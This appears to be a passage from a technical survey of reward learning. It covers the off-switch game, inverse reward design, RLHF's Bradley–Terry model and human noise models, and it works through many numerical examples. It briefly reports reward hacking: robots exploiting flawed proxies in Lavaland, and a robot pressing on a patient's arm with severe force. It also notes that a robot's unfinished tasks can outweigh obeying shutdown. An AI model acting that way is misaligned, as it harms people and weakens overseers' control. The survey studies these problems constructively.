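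They propose letting people answer that they can't compare two options, and having the robot learn several utility functions. This gives up *completeness*, expected-utility theory's assumption that people can rank any two options. With that change, they recover results very similar to the original ones, and deferring to a rational human is again never worse than the alternatives. They therefore consider the usual way of collecting RLHF preferences, in which annotators must pick a winner, "flawed from the start". That seems too strong on this evidence. With enough forced choices, a robot could still learn how the person weighs taste against sleep on average, although a single noise level would describe the person's behaviour badly.

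They keep the assumption that the prior is common knowledge, but they give up another part of expected-utility theory for shutdown commands. If obeying a command is worth only a fixed bonus, enough unfinished tasks will outweigh it. They therefore propose that obeying take absolute priority, so that the robot compares options by their value for the task only when those options comply equally well with the command.

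This comes close to the override Carey wanted, and it no longer relies on the robot's uncertainty to protect the switch. Benavoli and colleagues assume that human noise affects only judgments about the task, because a shutdown command is simple enough for a fallible person to get right. That assumption is more plausible for an adult operator than for the toddler in the self-driving car, whose command to stop would also take absolute priority.

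## Inverse reward design, 2017

The off-switch game assumes that the robot is uncertain about what people want. Many robots have no such uncertainty because they optimize a reward function exactly as an engineer wrote it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should instead treat this function as evidence about what the engineer wants.

### A reward function as evidence

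"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to travel to a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. She doesn't think of lava. When the robot comes across some, its reward function gives lava an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive straight into it.

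The reward function Alice wrote is a *proxy reward*, and the one she wants the robot to optimize is the *true reward*. Inverse reward design (IRD) infers the true reward from the proxy and the *training environment*, the setting she had in mind when she wrote it. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in training, as measured by the true reward. Alice would probably have written a different proxy if she preferred grass to dirt, so her proxy is good evidence that she prefers dirt, but it is no evidence about her preferences on lava.

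Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to ordinary conversation. If someone tells us that some of the apples are red, we usually infer that not all of them are, because otherwise the speaker would have said so.

### The designer's noisy choice

As in maximum-entropy IRL, the reward of a path ζ is a weighted sum of its feature counts. Let w̃ be the proxy's weights and w\* the true ones. The probability that the designer writes w̃ is:

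P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β × E[w\*·f(ζ)])

E is the average over the paths the designer expects a robot with this proxy to take in training. This is the Boltzmann rule again, where the choice set is all the proxies the designer could write and the value of each is the true reward it would produce in training.

The exponential also appears inside the average, because IRD assumes that the designer expects the robot to follow the 2008 path distribution, in which a path's probability is proportional to exp(w̃·f(ζ)). In this model, therefore, the designer is noisy and expects the robot to be noisy too.

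Suppose the training environment has a dirt route and a grass route, and Alice can write only two proxies. One makes the dirt route better by 2, and the other makes the grass route better by 2. She expects the robot to take the dirt route 88% of the time with the pro-dirt proxy and 12% of the time with the other. If she truly prefers the dirt route by 1, the proxies are worth 0.88 and 0.12 to her. With β = 5, she writes the pro-dirt proxy with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−5 × 0.76)), or 98%. If she prefers the grass route by 1, she writes it 2% of the time. A robot that starts from even odds and receives the pro-dirt proxy is therefore 98% sure that she prefers dirt. If she were modeled as expecting a perfect robot, the figure would be 99.3%.

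### A constant that is hard to compute

With more than a handful of proxies, the calculation becomes very difficult. The robot's belief about the true weights is:

P(w\* = w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·f̃) / Z̃(w)

Here f̃ denotes the average feature counts that the proxy leads to in training. Z̃(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. Ten weights with ten possible values each give ten billion proxies, and finding the behaviour each one leads to means solving a planning problem.

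The robot can't ignore Z̃(w), because it depends on w. It doesn't cancel when the robot compares two candidates for w, so even the random walk used in Bayesian IRL would have to compute it. Statisticians call a likelihood like this *doubly intractable*.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums the exponentials over a random sample of proxies instead of all of them. They found that including the candidate w itself in the sample helped. This makes sense because someone who wants w will usually get good behaviour by writing w, so leaving w out can make Z̃(w) much too small.

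The other approximation borrows the constant from maximum-entropy IRL, a sum over paths, and raises it to the power β:

Z(w) = (Σ exp(w·f(ζ)))^β

The problem then becomes ordinary IRL. The robot works out how the proxy would make it behave in training, treats that behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, and infers her reward from those demonstrations. The more reliable it assumes Alice is as a designer, the larger β is.

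The approximation can change what the robot infers. In the two-route example, suppose the robot compares two hypotheses, that Alice prefers dirt by 1 and that she prefers it by 10. Under the exact model, her proxy is almost equally likely in both cases. Under the approximation, the stronger preference fits about 45 times worse than the weaker one, because the imaginary demonstrations take the grass route 12% of the time and someone who preferred dirt that strongly would almost never take it.

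### Terrain the designer never tested

Suppose two candidate rewards agree about grass and dirt, but one gives −10 for crossing lava and the other gives +10. The training environment contains no lava, so the lava weight doesn't affect the reward of any path. Every proxy is therefore worth the same under both candidates, and the two candidates have equal likelihoods. If the robot started with even odds between them, its odds remain even.

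This holds for any β and for any model, exponential or not, in which the designer's choice depends only on how well the robot does in training. IRD therefore also ignores the lava weight in the proxy itself. If Alice had added a lava penalty as a precaution but had not put any lava in the training environment, the penalty would not change the robot's belief.

Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose crossing saves time worth 2. The average lava weight is 0, so the expected reward is 2 for crossing and 0 for going round. A robot that maximizes expected reward therefore crosses, in line with Ramachandran and Amir's averaging theorem.

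IRD therefore needs a risk-averse planner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of reward functions from the robot's belief and pick the path with the best worst-case score. Crossing scores −8 at worst and going round scores 0, so the robot goes round. This decision comes from the prior and the planner, not from the assumption that the designer is noisy.

The planner can find the worst case once for the whole path or separately at each step. In a preliminary comparison, the step-by-step version was much more reliable. The whole-path version works well only if a single sampled reward function assigns low reward to every kind of dangerous terrain, whereas the step-by-step version can use a different function for each kind.

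A worst-case planner also needs a reference point, because the designer's choices depend only on differences in reward. Suppose one sampled reward function makes action A better than B by 5, and another makes B better than A by 1. If we set the value of B to zero in both, A scores −1 at worst and the robot picks B. If we set A to zero, B scores −5 at worst and the robot picks A. The researchers got the best results by setting the reward of the average behaviour in training to zero, so that a robot in doubt tries to do what it would have done in training. They suspected this worked because their training and test maps were similar.

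Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that caution also has a drawback, since a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold too.

### The Lavaland experiments

"Inverse Reward Design" tested IRD in simulated grids called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The paper compared a robot that took the proxy literally with risk-averse robots that each used one of the two approximations, measuring the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

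| Condition | What the robot could detect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | An indicator for each terrain, including lava | IRD robots avoided the lava |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors that agreed in training but disagreed about lava | IRD robots entered lava less often than the literal robot |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per square, with no lava indicator | IRD robots again avoided the lava |
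| Classifier features | Labels from a classifier that knew only dirt, grass and target | All the robots did worse |

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy by exploiting a flaw in it. In the reward-hacking condition, lava gave the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other. Weights on either sensor would have explained the proxy equally well, so the cautious robot went to a target that matched on both sensors.

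The last two conditions are more realistic, since engineers seldom build a detector for something they have forgotten. With raw observations, the researchers fitted the proxy to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain. With classifier features, the classifier had to give every lava square a familiar label, and it was fairly likely to label at least one of them as the target. IRD did worse here partly because it assumed a linear reward, while the classifier made the reward a non-linear function of the observations.

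The experiments show that the method can keep a robot away from unfamiliar terrain, but they provide little evidence about the model of the designer. They had no human participants, and in the two conditions with indicators the researchers chose the proxy at random. A robot that avoided anything absent from training might have done as well on the lava measure.

### A designer who keeps forgetting the same thing

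Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model implies independent errors. They left systematic errors, and studies with human designers, to future work.

Suppose Alice is now programming a garden robot. She wants it to go around flower beds, but she always forgets them when she writes a reward and doesn't notice the crushed flowers when she checks the robot's behaviour. Unlike the lava, the flower beds are present in training. She writes a separate proxy reward for each of ten gardens, and each one sends the robot across a bed.

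The robot considers two hypotheses: Alice prefers going round the bed by 1 unit of reward, or she prefers crossing it by 1 because that is quicker. For simplicity, suppose that β = 1, that Alice expects a perfect robot, and that in each garden she chooses between a proxy that leads across the bed and one that leads round it. As with the smoker's cigarettes, each garden then multiplies the odds for the wrong hypothesis by 2.7, and ten gardens multiply them by about 22,000.

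Risk-averse planning is unlikely to help at this point, because if the robot draws a thousand reward functions from its belief, there is a 96% chance that none of them protects the flowers. IRD works well for lava, which Alice never tested. Her tests did include the flower beds, but she overlooked them, and IRD treats that oversight as a deliberate choice.

Correcting the mistake later may not be enough. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) explains how to add a new feature partway through the design process. The robot recalculates its belief from all the earlier proxies as if the new feature had been available from the start. If Alice remembers the flowers in the eleventh garden, her new proxy divides the odds in favour of crossing by 2.7, which still leaves them at about 8,000 to one.

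The choice set causes this problem. If the robot compared each early proxy only with others that lacked the flower feature, all of them would lead it across the flower bed, so the first ten gardens would provide no evidence about flowers. The eleventh garden would then be enough to make going around the bed the more likely preference.

### Asking the designer

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) addresses a different kind of forgetting. In its example, Alice is programming an agent to buy plane tickets. She adjusts the reward until the agent buys the right ticket in training, but she never penalizes overnight flights, because the agent never wrongly picks one. A finished proxy reward shows only which behaviour is best in training, so IRD remains uncertain about overnight flights.

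Active IRD asks Alice to choose between a few reward functions, which the program selects to make her answer as informative as possible. In the example, both options ignore stopovers. One leads the agent to buy a $6 flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither is her favourite, but she prefers the $8 flight, so the program infers that she dislikes flying overnight. Offering only a few options also makes the normalizing constant much easier to compute, because it is a sum over just those options.

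The researchers tested this on a choice among 100 flights and on a navigation task. Small questions led to better decisions in new environments than full IRD after as few as five answers, even when the program chose them at random, and carefully chosen questions did better still. In another test, the true reward depended on interactions between features. The program learned this reward well from questions about simple weighted sums, but when it wrongly assumed that the true reward was also a weighted sum, its uncertainty fell and it still made poor decisions.

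Simulated designers answered all the questions. They followed the Boltzmann rule with β = 0.5, the same value the program assumed, so its human model was correctly specified. Questions like these might help the gardener if comparing two routes made her notice the flowers, but if she still overlooked them, her answers would repeat the error. Active IRD also can't learn the value of lava when the training environment contains none.

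*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives theoretical support for asking questions after deployment as well. It studies very capable agents that optimize a reward function fixed in advance, and proves that, under certain conditions, a safe reward function would have to contain a prohibitive amount of information about the designer's preferences. One condition is that learning the value of one group of outcomes reveals nothing about the value of the others. IRD can't supply the missing information, because its belief comes only from the proxy, the training environment and the prior. The paper suggests that agents should keep updating their objective as they work, partly by asking about outcomes they are unsure of.

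### Tests with human designers

In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) used the IRD model with real people. Participants set the weights of a reward function with sliders, either once for a whole set of environments or separately for each one. The program combined the separate rewards into a single belief, and the robot planned with the average reward under that belief. In this version the designer expects the robot to plan perfectly, so the exponential appears only once.

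Thirty people designed rewards for a grid world, and sixty designed them for a robot arm moving near a person and a vase. In the grid world, applying IRD to the single joint reward improved the robot's performance in new environments, and using separate rewards improved it further. Across the two studies, designing rewards separately took about 51% less time than the usual practice of designing them jointly, and led to about 70% less regret.

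Participants could see the path they were meant to produce and had a slider for every feature that mattered, so they could set a slider badly but could not forget a feature or misjudge what they wanted. The studies therefore test how IRD handles slips better than they test how it handles systematic errors.

He and Dragan's study was closer to real design work. They asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to write rewards for a simulated car according to their own preferences. After each attempt, the program gave the expert a new traffic scene, chosen at random, for its difficulty, or for how informative the expert's next reward was expected to be. The scenes chosen to be informative led to the fewest violations, such as collisions or leaving the track. Some of these scenes looked easy. In one, the road was nearly empty, with only two other cars, but the current reward made the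 car crash. A scene like this can draw a designer's attention to something they overlooked, which inference from the existing proxies would not do.

There is good evidence that experts make systematic errors. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 reinforcement-learning experts to train an agent to stay fed for as long as possible in a small grid. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and food and water were in different corners. In this simple task, 53% of the experts wrote rewards whose optimal behaviour differed significantly from what they wanted.

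Many of the mistakes arose because the experts tended to use rewards to rate how good each situation was, while a learning algorithm adds rewards up over time. Suppose an expert gives a reward of 1 for being fed and 0.8 for being hungry but not thirsty. These ratings seem sensible, but the agent may earn more by standing next to the water all day than by walking back and forth to the food. An IRD robot that worked out the optimal behaviour for this proxy would take that behaviour as evidence that the expert wanted the agent to stand by the water.

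Booth and colleagues regard their results as support for IRD, because the experts' rewards were only rough evidence of their goals. The results do support that basic idea, but the experts' shared misunderstanding is evidence against the assumption that errors are independent. Booth and colleagues also found that 68% of the experts had tuned their rewards to a particular algorithm or its settings. To interpret such a reward correctly, a robot would need to know which algorithm the designer had in mind, and the 2008 path distribution could be a poor substitute for it.

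*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a method that trains a policy to do well against every proxy sufficiently correlated with the true reward. The method doesn't model the designer's choice, so it needs no β, but it does need an assumption about how closely the proxy correlates with the true reward.

The designer is now often a language model. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function, a learning algorithm trains a robot on it, and the language model revises it based on the results. The revisions mostly adjust the weights of existing terms, so a consideration missing from the first draft may well stay missing. In one simulated task, a robot trained this way to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed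 on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Candidate rewards written by the same language model are likely to share some omissions, and a robot that assumed their errors were independent would treat each repeated omission as further evidence that the missing consideration didn't matter.

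## Reward-rational choice, one formula for every kind of feedback

The owner of a household robot might show it how to lay the table, push its arm away from a vase, switch it off and adjust its reward function. Researchers had developed a separate method for learning from each of these actions. In 2020, Jeon and colleagues noticed that the methods used the same model of the human, or could with small changes, so a robot could learn from all of this feedback with one formula. They call feedback that fits the formula a *reward-rational choice*.

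### Options and what they stand for

The formula treats each piece of feedback as a Boltzmann choice from a choice set. The choice set is often *implicit*, meaning nobody shows the person a list, so the researcher has to work out what else the person could have done. For example, someone who presses an off switch could have left it alone.

A robot's reward function scores trajectories, so it has no score for a push or a button press. Jeon and colleagues therefore add a *grounding function*, ψ, which maps each option to the robot trajectory, or the mix of trajectories, that it stands for. The person chooses option c with probability:

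P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[r(ψ(c))])

Here r is the reward of a trajectory, and E takes the average if the option stands for several. In the table, ξᴿ is the trajectory the robot had planned:

| Feedback | Choice set | What the chosen option stands for | Probability proportional to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every possible trajectory | The trajectory shown, ξ | exp(β r(ξ)) |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | The trajectory picked, ξ₁ | exp(β r(ξ₁)) |
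| Physical correction | Every push the person could give | The planned trajectory, bent by the push Δq | exp(β r(ξᴿ + A⁻¹Δq)) |
| Off-switch press | Pressing, or doing nothing | The trajectory so far, then standing still, ξ⁰ | exp(β r(ξ⁰)) |
| Proxy reward | Every reward function the designer could write | What the robot does in training with that proxy | exp(β E[r(ξ)]) |

The last two rows restate the off-switch game and inverse reward design. Not pressing the off switch stands for ξᴿ, because the robot then continues with its plan.

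Corrections have the least obvious grounding. If someone lifts a robot's arm by ten centimetres halfway through a movement, they presumably don't want the arm to jump at that instant and drop back. The matrix A links each moment of the trajectory to its neighbours, so the change spreads smoothly before and after the push. The robot then compares the resulting trajectory with those that other pushes would have produced.

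Jeon and colleagues fit several more kinds of feedback into the same scheme. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but someone who wanted that would probably have said so. The robot can account for this if its choice set includes other instructions. A punishment stands for the trajectory the person had expected, because people tend to judge a robot against their expectations. An untrodden carpet is also evidence, since the people who live there must have chosen to walk round it. Jeon and colleagues had to alter the original method slightly to fit this last case into the scheme.

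They also give a new argument for the exponential, based on Herbert Simon's idea that people *satisfice*, or settle for a good enough option. Suppose all we know is that someone's choices fall short of the best option by ε on average. The highest-entropy distribution that fits this is the Boltzmann rule, with a smaller β for a larger ε. With two options that differ in value by 1, for example, an average shortfall of 0.27 gives β = 1. Like the maximum-entropy argument about taxi drivers, this argument is about what an observer should assume when they know only one average, and it doesn't show that people's mistakes have this pattern.

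### Multiplying the evidence

Once every kind of feedback has a probability under each reward function, a robot can combine them by multiplication:

P(all the feedback | r) = P(c₁ | r) × P(c₂ | r) × … × P(cₙ | r)

Each factor has its own choice set, grounding and β. Suppose a robot carrying coffee to a table can go across a rug or round it. It starts with even odds on two hypotheses, that the person wants it to go round and that they want it to go across. For simplicity, let each piece of feedback be a choice between two options whose values differ by 1, in opposite directions under the two hypotheses. Each piece then multiplies the odds by e^β.

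The person picks the route round the rug in a comparison (β = 2), switches the robot off as it heads for the rug (β = 1), and steers it round the rug with a clumsy joystick (β = 0.5). Together, these choices put the odds that the person prefers going round at 7.4 × 2.7 × 1.65, or about 33 to 1, so the robot is 97% confident of that preference.

Multiplying the likelihoods is valid only if the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward function. Different kinds of feedback from the same person can violate this condition. If the person wrongly believes that the robot's wheels are muddy, that belief can explain the comparison, the button press and the steering, but the robot treats them as three independent pieces of evidence about the reward.

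Jeon and colleagues illustrate combining kinds of feedback with a robot arm that must trade off efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. A proxy reward that worked in two training environments was consistent with many reward functions, some of which produced bad movements elsewhere. After they added one improved trajectory and one comparison, every remaining reward function produced the right movement in two new environments as well. The feedback contained no errors, and the robot treated it as hard constraints, which is the β = ∞ version of the formula.

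Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) ran larger experiments in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, using six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments, mostly locomotion and driving tasks. Several kinds did about as well as comparisons, and descriptions of groups of similar situations generally did best. But they followed the 2020 formula only in part. They fitted ratings and descriptions by ordinary regression, and combined the kinds of feedback by training a separate reward model on each and using the models as an ensemble. They also replaced the huge choice set behind a demonstration with two options, the demonstration and a random trajectory. They chose this set because comparing demonstrations with random behaviour worked better in their tests than comparing them with mediocre behaviour, not because anyone had considered those two options.

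### The two-option case in language models

The formula for comparisons is older than Luce's axiom. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, and it is now usually called the *Bradley–Terry model*. It is the logistic curve that the Boltzmann rule gives for any two options:

P(ξ₁ preferred to ξ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(ξ₁) − r(ξ₂))))

In RLHF, the options are two answers to the same prompt. Developers usually build a *reward model* by taking a language model and replacing its final layer, so that it produces a single number for a prompt and an answer. They then train it to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, training reduces this loss, with β set to 1:

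loss = −ln P(preferred answer beats rejected answer)

Each adjustment is proportional to the probability that the reward model gives to the rejected answer. If the preferred answer is already ahead by 3, that probability is about 5%, so the comparison changes little. If it is behind by 3, the probability is about 95%. Comparisons that contradict the reward model therefore influence it most, whether the model or the annotator is mistaken.

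The Bradley–Terry model is still the default. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (October 2026) presents it as the standard framework for reward models, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) describes it as the basis of the most common training objective. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (April 2026) includes it in the standard recipe while proposing a change to other parts. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) already calls such models traditional, and argues that a preference alone doesn't show which qualities of an answer decided it.

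Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on the same formula. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) explains that DPO expresses the reward of an answer through the chatbot's own probabilities and substitutes this into the Bradley–Terry model. The expression includes a constant for each prompt that would be very hard to compute, but it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. It would cancel under any rule that depends only on the difference between two values, including Thurstone's, so DPO depends more on that property than on the exponential.

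*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the usual formula follows from logistic noise with its scale fixed at 1, which is equivalent to setting β = 1. Fixing the scale is harmless if all comparisons are equally noisy, because β can't be separated from the scale of the rewards using choices alone. Equal noise is less plausible when the same annotators judge both short jokes and long proofs.

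Other known weaknesses come from giving each answer a single score. The model implies that if people usually prefer A to B and B to C, they usually prefer A to C, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that real preferences violate this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists another limit, that an answer's reward is the same whatever the alternatives were. Luce's axiom likewise assumes that an option's strength doesn't depend on the alternatives, and one of the oldest objections to the axiom concerns what happens when the alternatives change.

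### A car and two buses

Gérard Debreu raised the objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book. In its best-known version, someone who can travel by car or blue bus finds them equally good and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a red bus, identical except for its colour. All three options have the same strength, so Luce's rule gives each a probability of 1/3. But a person who doesn't care about colour should still take the car half the time and each bus a quarter of the time.

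The axiom requires the odds between the car and the blue bus to stay at 1 to 1, but intuitively they should be 2 to 1. Changing β doesn't help, because equally good options get equal shares at every β. Blavatskyy notes in *Debreu's choice model* (2024) that Debreu's own example was a choice between a Debussy quartet and two performances of the same Beethoven symphony under different conductors. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) applies the objection to language, where adding "feline" to a choice between "dog" and "cat" shouldn't make anyone less likely to say "dog".

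A robot that ignores the objection also draws the wrong lessons from what it sees. Suppose it considers two hypotheses, that the person prefers the car by 1 and that they prefer any bus by 1, with β = 1. This is how much one observed trip multiplies the odds for the hypothesis it supports:

| Identical buses | After a trip by car | After a trip by bus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
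| 10 | 6.0 | 1.2 |

With ten buses, the robot learns a lot from a trip by car and almost nothing from a trip by bus, although the extra buses changed nothing the person cares about. This is because the robot treats a person who takes the car as having turned down ten separate alternatives.

In RLHF, each annotator sees only two answers. This avoids the problem if all annotators share the same rewards and follow the Bradley–Terry model, because the learned rewards then approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that near-duplicates can change the result when annotators differ. The standard method ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others, so duplicating an answer gives comparisons with it more weight.

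Suppose twenty annotators compare three descriptions of Paris and always pick the one they prefer. Seven rank them romance, art, food; five rank them romance, food, art; and eight rank them art, food, romance. Romance wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. Art wins 40% against romance and 75% against food, an average of 57.5%, so romance has the highest average. If we add a second, nearly identical description of the food, romance still averages 60%, but art rises to (40 + 75 + 75) / 3, or 63.3%, and takes the lead.

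Procaccia and colleagues produced the same kind of reversal with descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and judged them while playing three types of annotator. The reward model gave higher rewards to romance at first, and to art after they added near-copies to the data. They propose weighting each answer by how different it is from the rest, so that two copies share the weight of one. With these weights, adding the near-copies hardly changed the rewards. They designed this case to show the problem, and leave open how common it is in real training data.

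They also prove that if annotators differ, no method, however it weights the comparisons, can always recover their average reward, even with unlimited data. Different average rewards can produce the same pooled data. Suppose two annotators between them choose answer A over B 45% of the time. If one chooses A 50% of the time and the other 40%, A is worse by 0.2 on average. If one chooses it 89.9% of the time and the other 0.1%, A is worse by about 2.4.

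### Paths that are nearly the same

Nearly every robot trajectory has countless near-copies, since an arm can pass a vase at a distance of 20 centimetres, or 20.1, or 20.2. A wide gap between two obstacles has room for more of these similar paths than a narrow one, so a Boltzmann model predicts that people are more likely to use the wide gap even when both are equally good.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, changed the formula so that similar trajectories share their probability:

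P(ξ) ∝ exp(r(ξ)) / (total similarity of ξ to all trajectories, itself included)

The similarity between two trajectories falls along a bell curve as the distance between their features grows, and the program sets the curve's width automatically. In the bus example, the car is similar only to itself, for a total of 1, and each bus is similar to itself and the other bus, for a total of 2. The car therefore gets a weight of 1 and each bus a weight of 1/2, which gives the intuitive probabilities. If no two options resemble each other, the formula reduces to the Boltzmann rule.

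Bobu and colleagues tested this on people by asking online participants to pick a path round an obstacle. One group chose between equally short paths on the left and right, and 47.5% went left. Another group of 37 saw the same left path and three similar paths on the right. Given the first group's choices, the Boltzmann rule predicts that 23% of the second group would go left, and LESS predicts 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%, which was statistically significantly different from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction.

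Fifteen participants went left, while the Boltzmann rule predicts between 8 and 9 and LESS predicts between 17 and 18. This is good evidence against counting every path separately, but it shows little about the noise in any one person's choices. Each participant chose only once, so the result would look the same if everyone had a firm preference for one side and ignored the extra paths.

LESS also changes what a robot infers from a demonstration. As in the bus example, a Boltzmann robot learns too little from a path with many near-copies and too much from an isolated one. In simulations, each model recovered the true reward better when the simulated people followed that model, so the advantage of LESS depends on whether real people behave as it predicts.

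In the last experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee, for example to keep it away from a laptop. The program couldn't list every possible trajectory, so it drew a random sample as the choice set. Bobu and colleagues repeated the inference with ten different samples to see how much the robot's beliefs varied. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent beliefs than the Boltzmann model from a single demonstration with samples of up to 100 trajectories, and there was no clear difference with 300 or more. When all 12 demonstrations were pooled, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a few isolated demonstrations dominated the Boltzmann inference every time, which would make it consistent but not necessarily right. The experiment couldn't measure accuracy because nobody knew the participants' true rewards.

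### Options the person never had

LESS still requires a choice set, and researchers can reasonably disagree about what that set contains. Jeon and colleagues model an off-switch press as a choice between pressing and doing nothing. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, model the press as a choice of when to press.

Suppose a robot is about to take three steps across a rug, and a person presses its off button after one. Each step on the rug is worth either −1 or +1 to the person, and the robot starts with even odds between the two. With β = 1, the robot assigns 88% probability to −1 after the press if the person's only alternative was to do nothing. If the person could have pressed at any step, the probability is only 73%, because they didn't press before the robot reached the rug, though they may just have been slow to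 reach the button.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when the robot assumes the wrong choice set. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a plain pack that was cheaper and contained more. A robot that assumes they considered both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

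If the robot compares "prefers the plain pack by 2" with "prefers the flashy pack by 2" at β = 1, one purchase makes it 88% confident of the wrong answer. If it knew the shopper had seen only one pack, it would learn nothing, because someone with a single option picks it whatever their preferences. The error from a wrong choice set can be systematic, because the shopper may well overlook the plain pack again next week, and each repeat multiplies the odds for the wrong answer by another 7.4.

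Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by which options the robot wrongly includes or leaves out, and by whether the best option was open to the person. They simulated people who demonstrated the best path open to them in small grids with lava, with 24 runs per class. Regret here is the reward that a robot loses compared with one that knows the real choice set, so a negative figure means that the mistake helped:

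| Class | Robot's error | Best option open to the person? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out some real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Includes some unavailable ones | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Both | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Includes some unavailable ones | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Both | No | 2.059 |

Errors in the A classes were harmless on average. A1 and A2 mirror each other exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. If a person would give the same demonstration whether their choice set was X or Y, a robot loses as much by assuming Y when the truth is X as it gains by assuming X when the truth is Y. The two mistakes cancel if they are equally likely. The proof doesn't use the exponential, so it would hold for other human models.

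Class B3 had by far the worst results, because the person's choice there can be the worst option in the robot's set. Suppose someone can demonstrate only two bad routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot doesn't know about the worse route but does know about several short, safe ones, it assumes the person rejected those and infers that they prefer long routes through lava. Such cases were uncommon, and the median regret was zero in every class, but the worst B3 run had a regret of almost 25.

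In B2 the robot's set contains all of the person's options, so if the person had at least two options, the robot can see that they avoided something worse. The peanut example belongs to B2, but the shopper had only one option, so the robot again learns the opposite of the truth.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards large choice sets, which make A2 more likely and B3 less likely. But they drew most of their choice sets at random, which they acknowledge isn't realistic. People's oversights have a pattern. Alice, for example, always forgot the flower beds when she programmed her garden robot. This is a case of B2, and the robot went wrong because its choice set was too large and included reward functions she never thought of. Freedman and colleagues also simulated one case of a more natural bias, in which the person considers only paths that end at the goal. Regret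 in that case was 0.67, about three times the B2 average.

### A separate β for each kind of feedback

The remaining setting is β. Ghosal and colleagues note that earlier work usually set it to 1 or another fixed value for every kind of feedback, even though comparing two paths is much easier than steering a robot along one.

The difference matters most when feedback conflicts. Suppose in the coffee example the person picks the route round the rug in a comparison, with a true β of 2, but steers the robot across the rug with the joystick, with a true β of 0.5. If the robot assumes β = 1 for both, the two pieces of feedback cancel out and it learns nothing. With the true values, the odds are e^1.5, about 4.5 to 1, in favour of going round.

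A shared β doesn't represent a person who is equally careful in every task. With two options that differ in value by 1, β = 1 gives an average shortfall of 0.27. With 100 options, one worth 1 and the rest worth 0, a person with β = 1 misses the best option 97% of the time. To keep the shortfall at 0.27, β would have to be about 5.6.

Ghosal and colleagues estimate β in a calibration phase. They tell the person what reward to aim for, collect feedback, and find the β that makes that feedback most probable. In simulations with Boltzmann-rational people, 20 pieces of calibration feedback were enough for the robot to learn almost as well as if it had known the true β. With the default of β = 1, the robot did much worse when people were very noisy.

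They also found that guessing β too low is safer than guessing it too high. If a person never errs, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones at any β, so a low guess only makes the robot less confident. If the person errs, a high guess makes the robot treat the error as strong evidence against the true reward, as with Russell's chess player.

Fitting β also helped with some simulated people who made systematic errors, such as giving too little weight to the future. It didn't help with those who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Their best-fitting β changed from one reward function to another, so a value from the calibration phase was wrong for the real task. When this optimism was strong, no reward function made a Boltzmann chooser behave like them.

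The value of β also affects which questions a robot should ask. Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations are most informative at first and comparisons later, but they used the formula with β = ∞. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people are noisy. Suppose a robot knows that a person's favourite dish is one of four, and the person can cook any of 100. The favourite is worth 1 and everything else 0. At β = 10, the person cooks the favourite 99.6% of the time, so the robot learns about four times as much from seeing one free choice of dish as from asking which of two of the four they prefer. At β = 1, the person cooks one of the 96 dishes that can't be the favourite 94% of the time, and the robot learns about eight times as much from the question as from the free choice.

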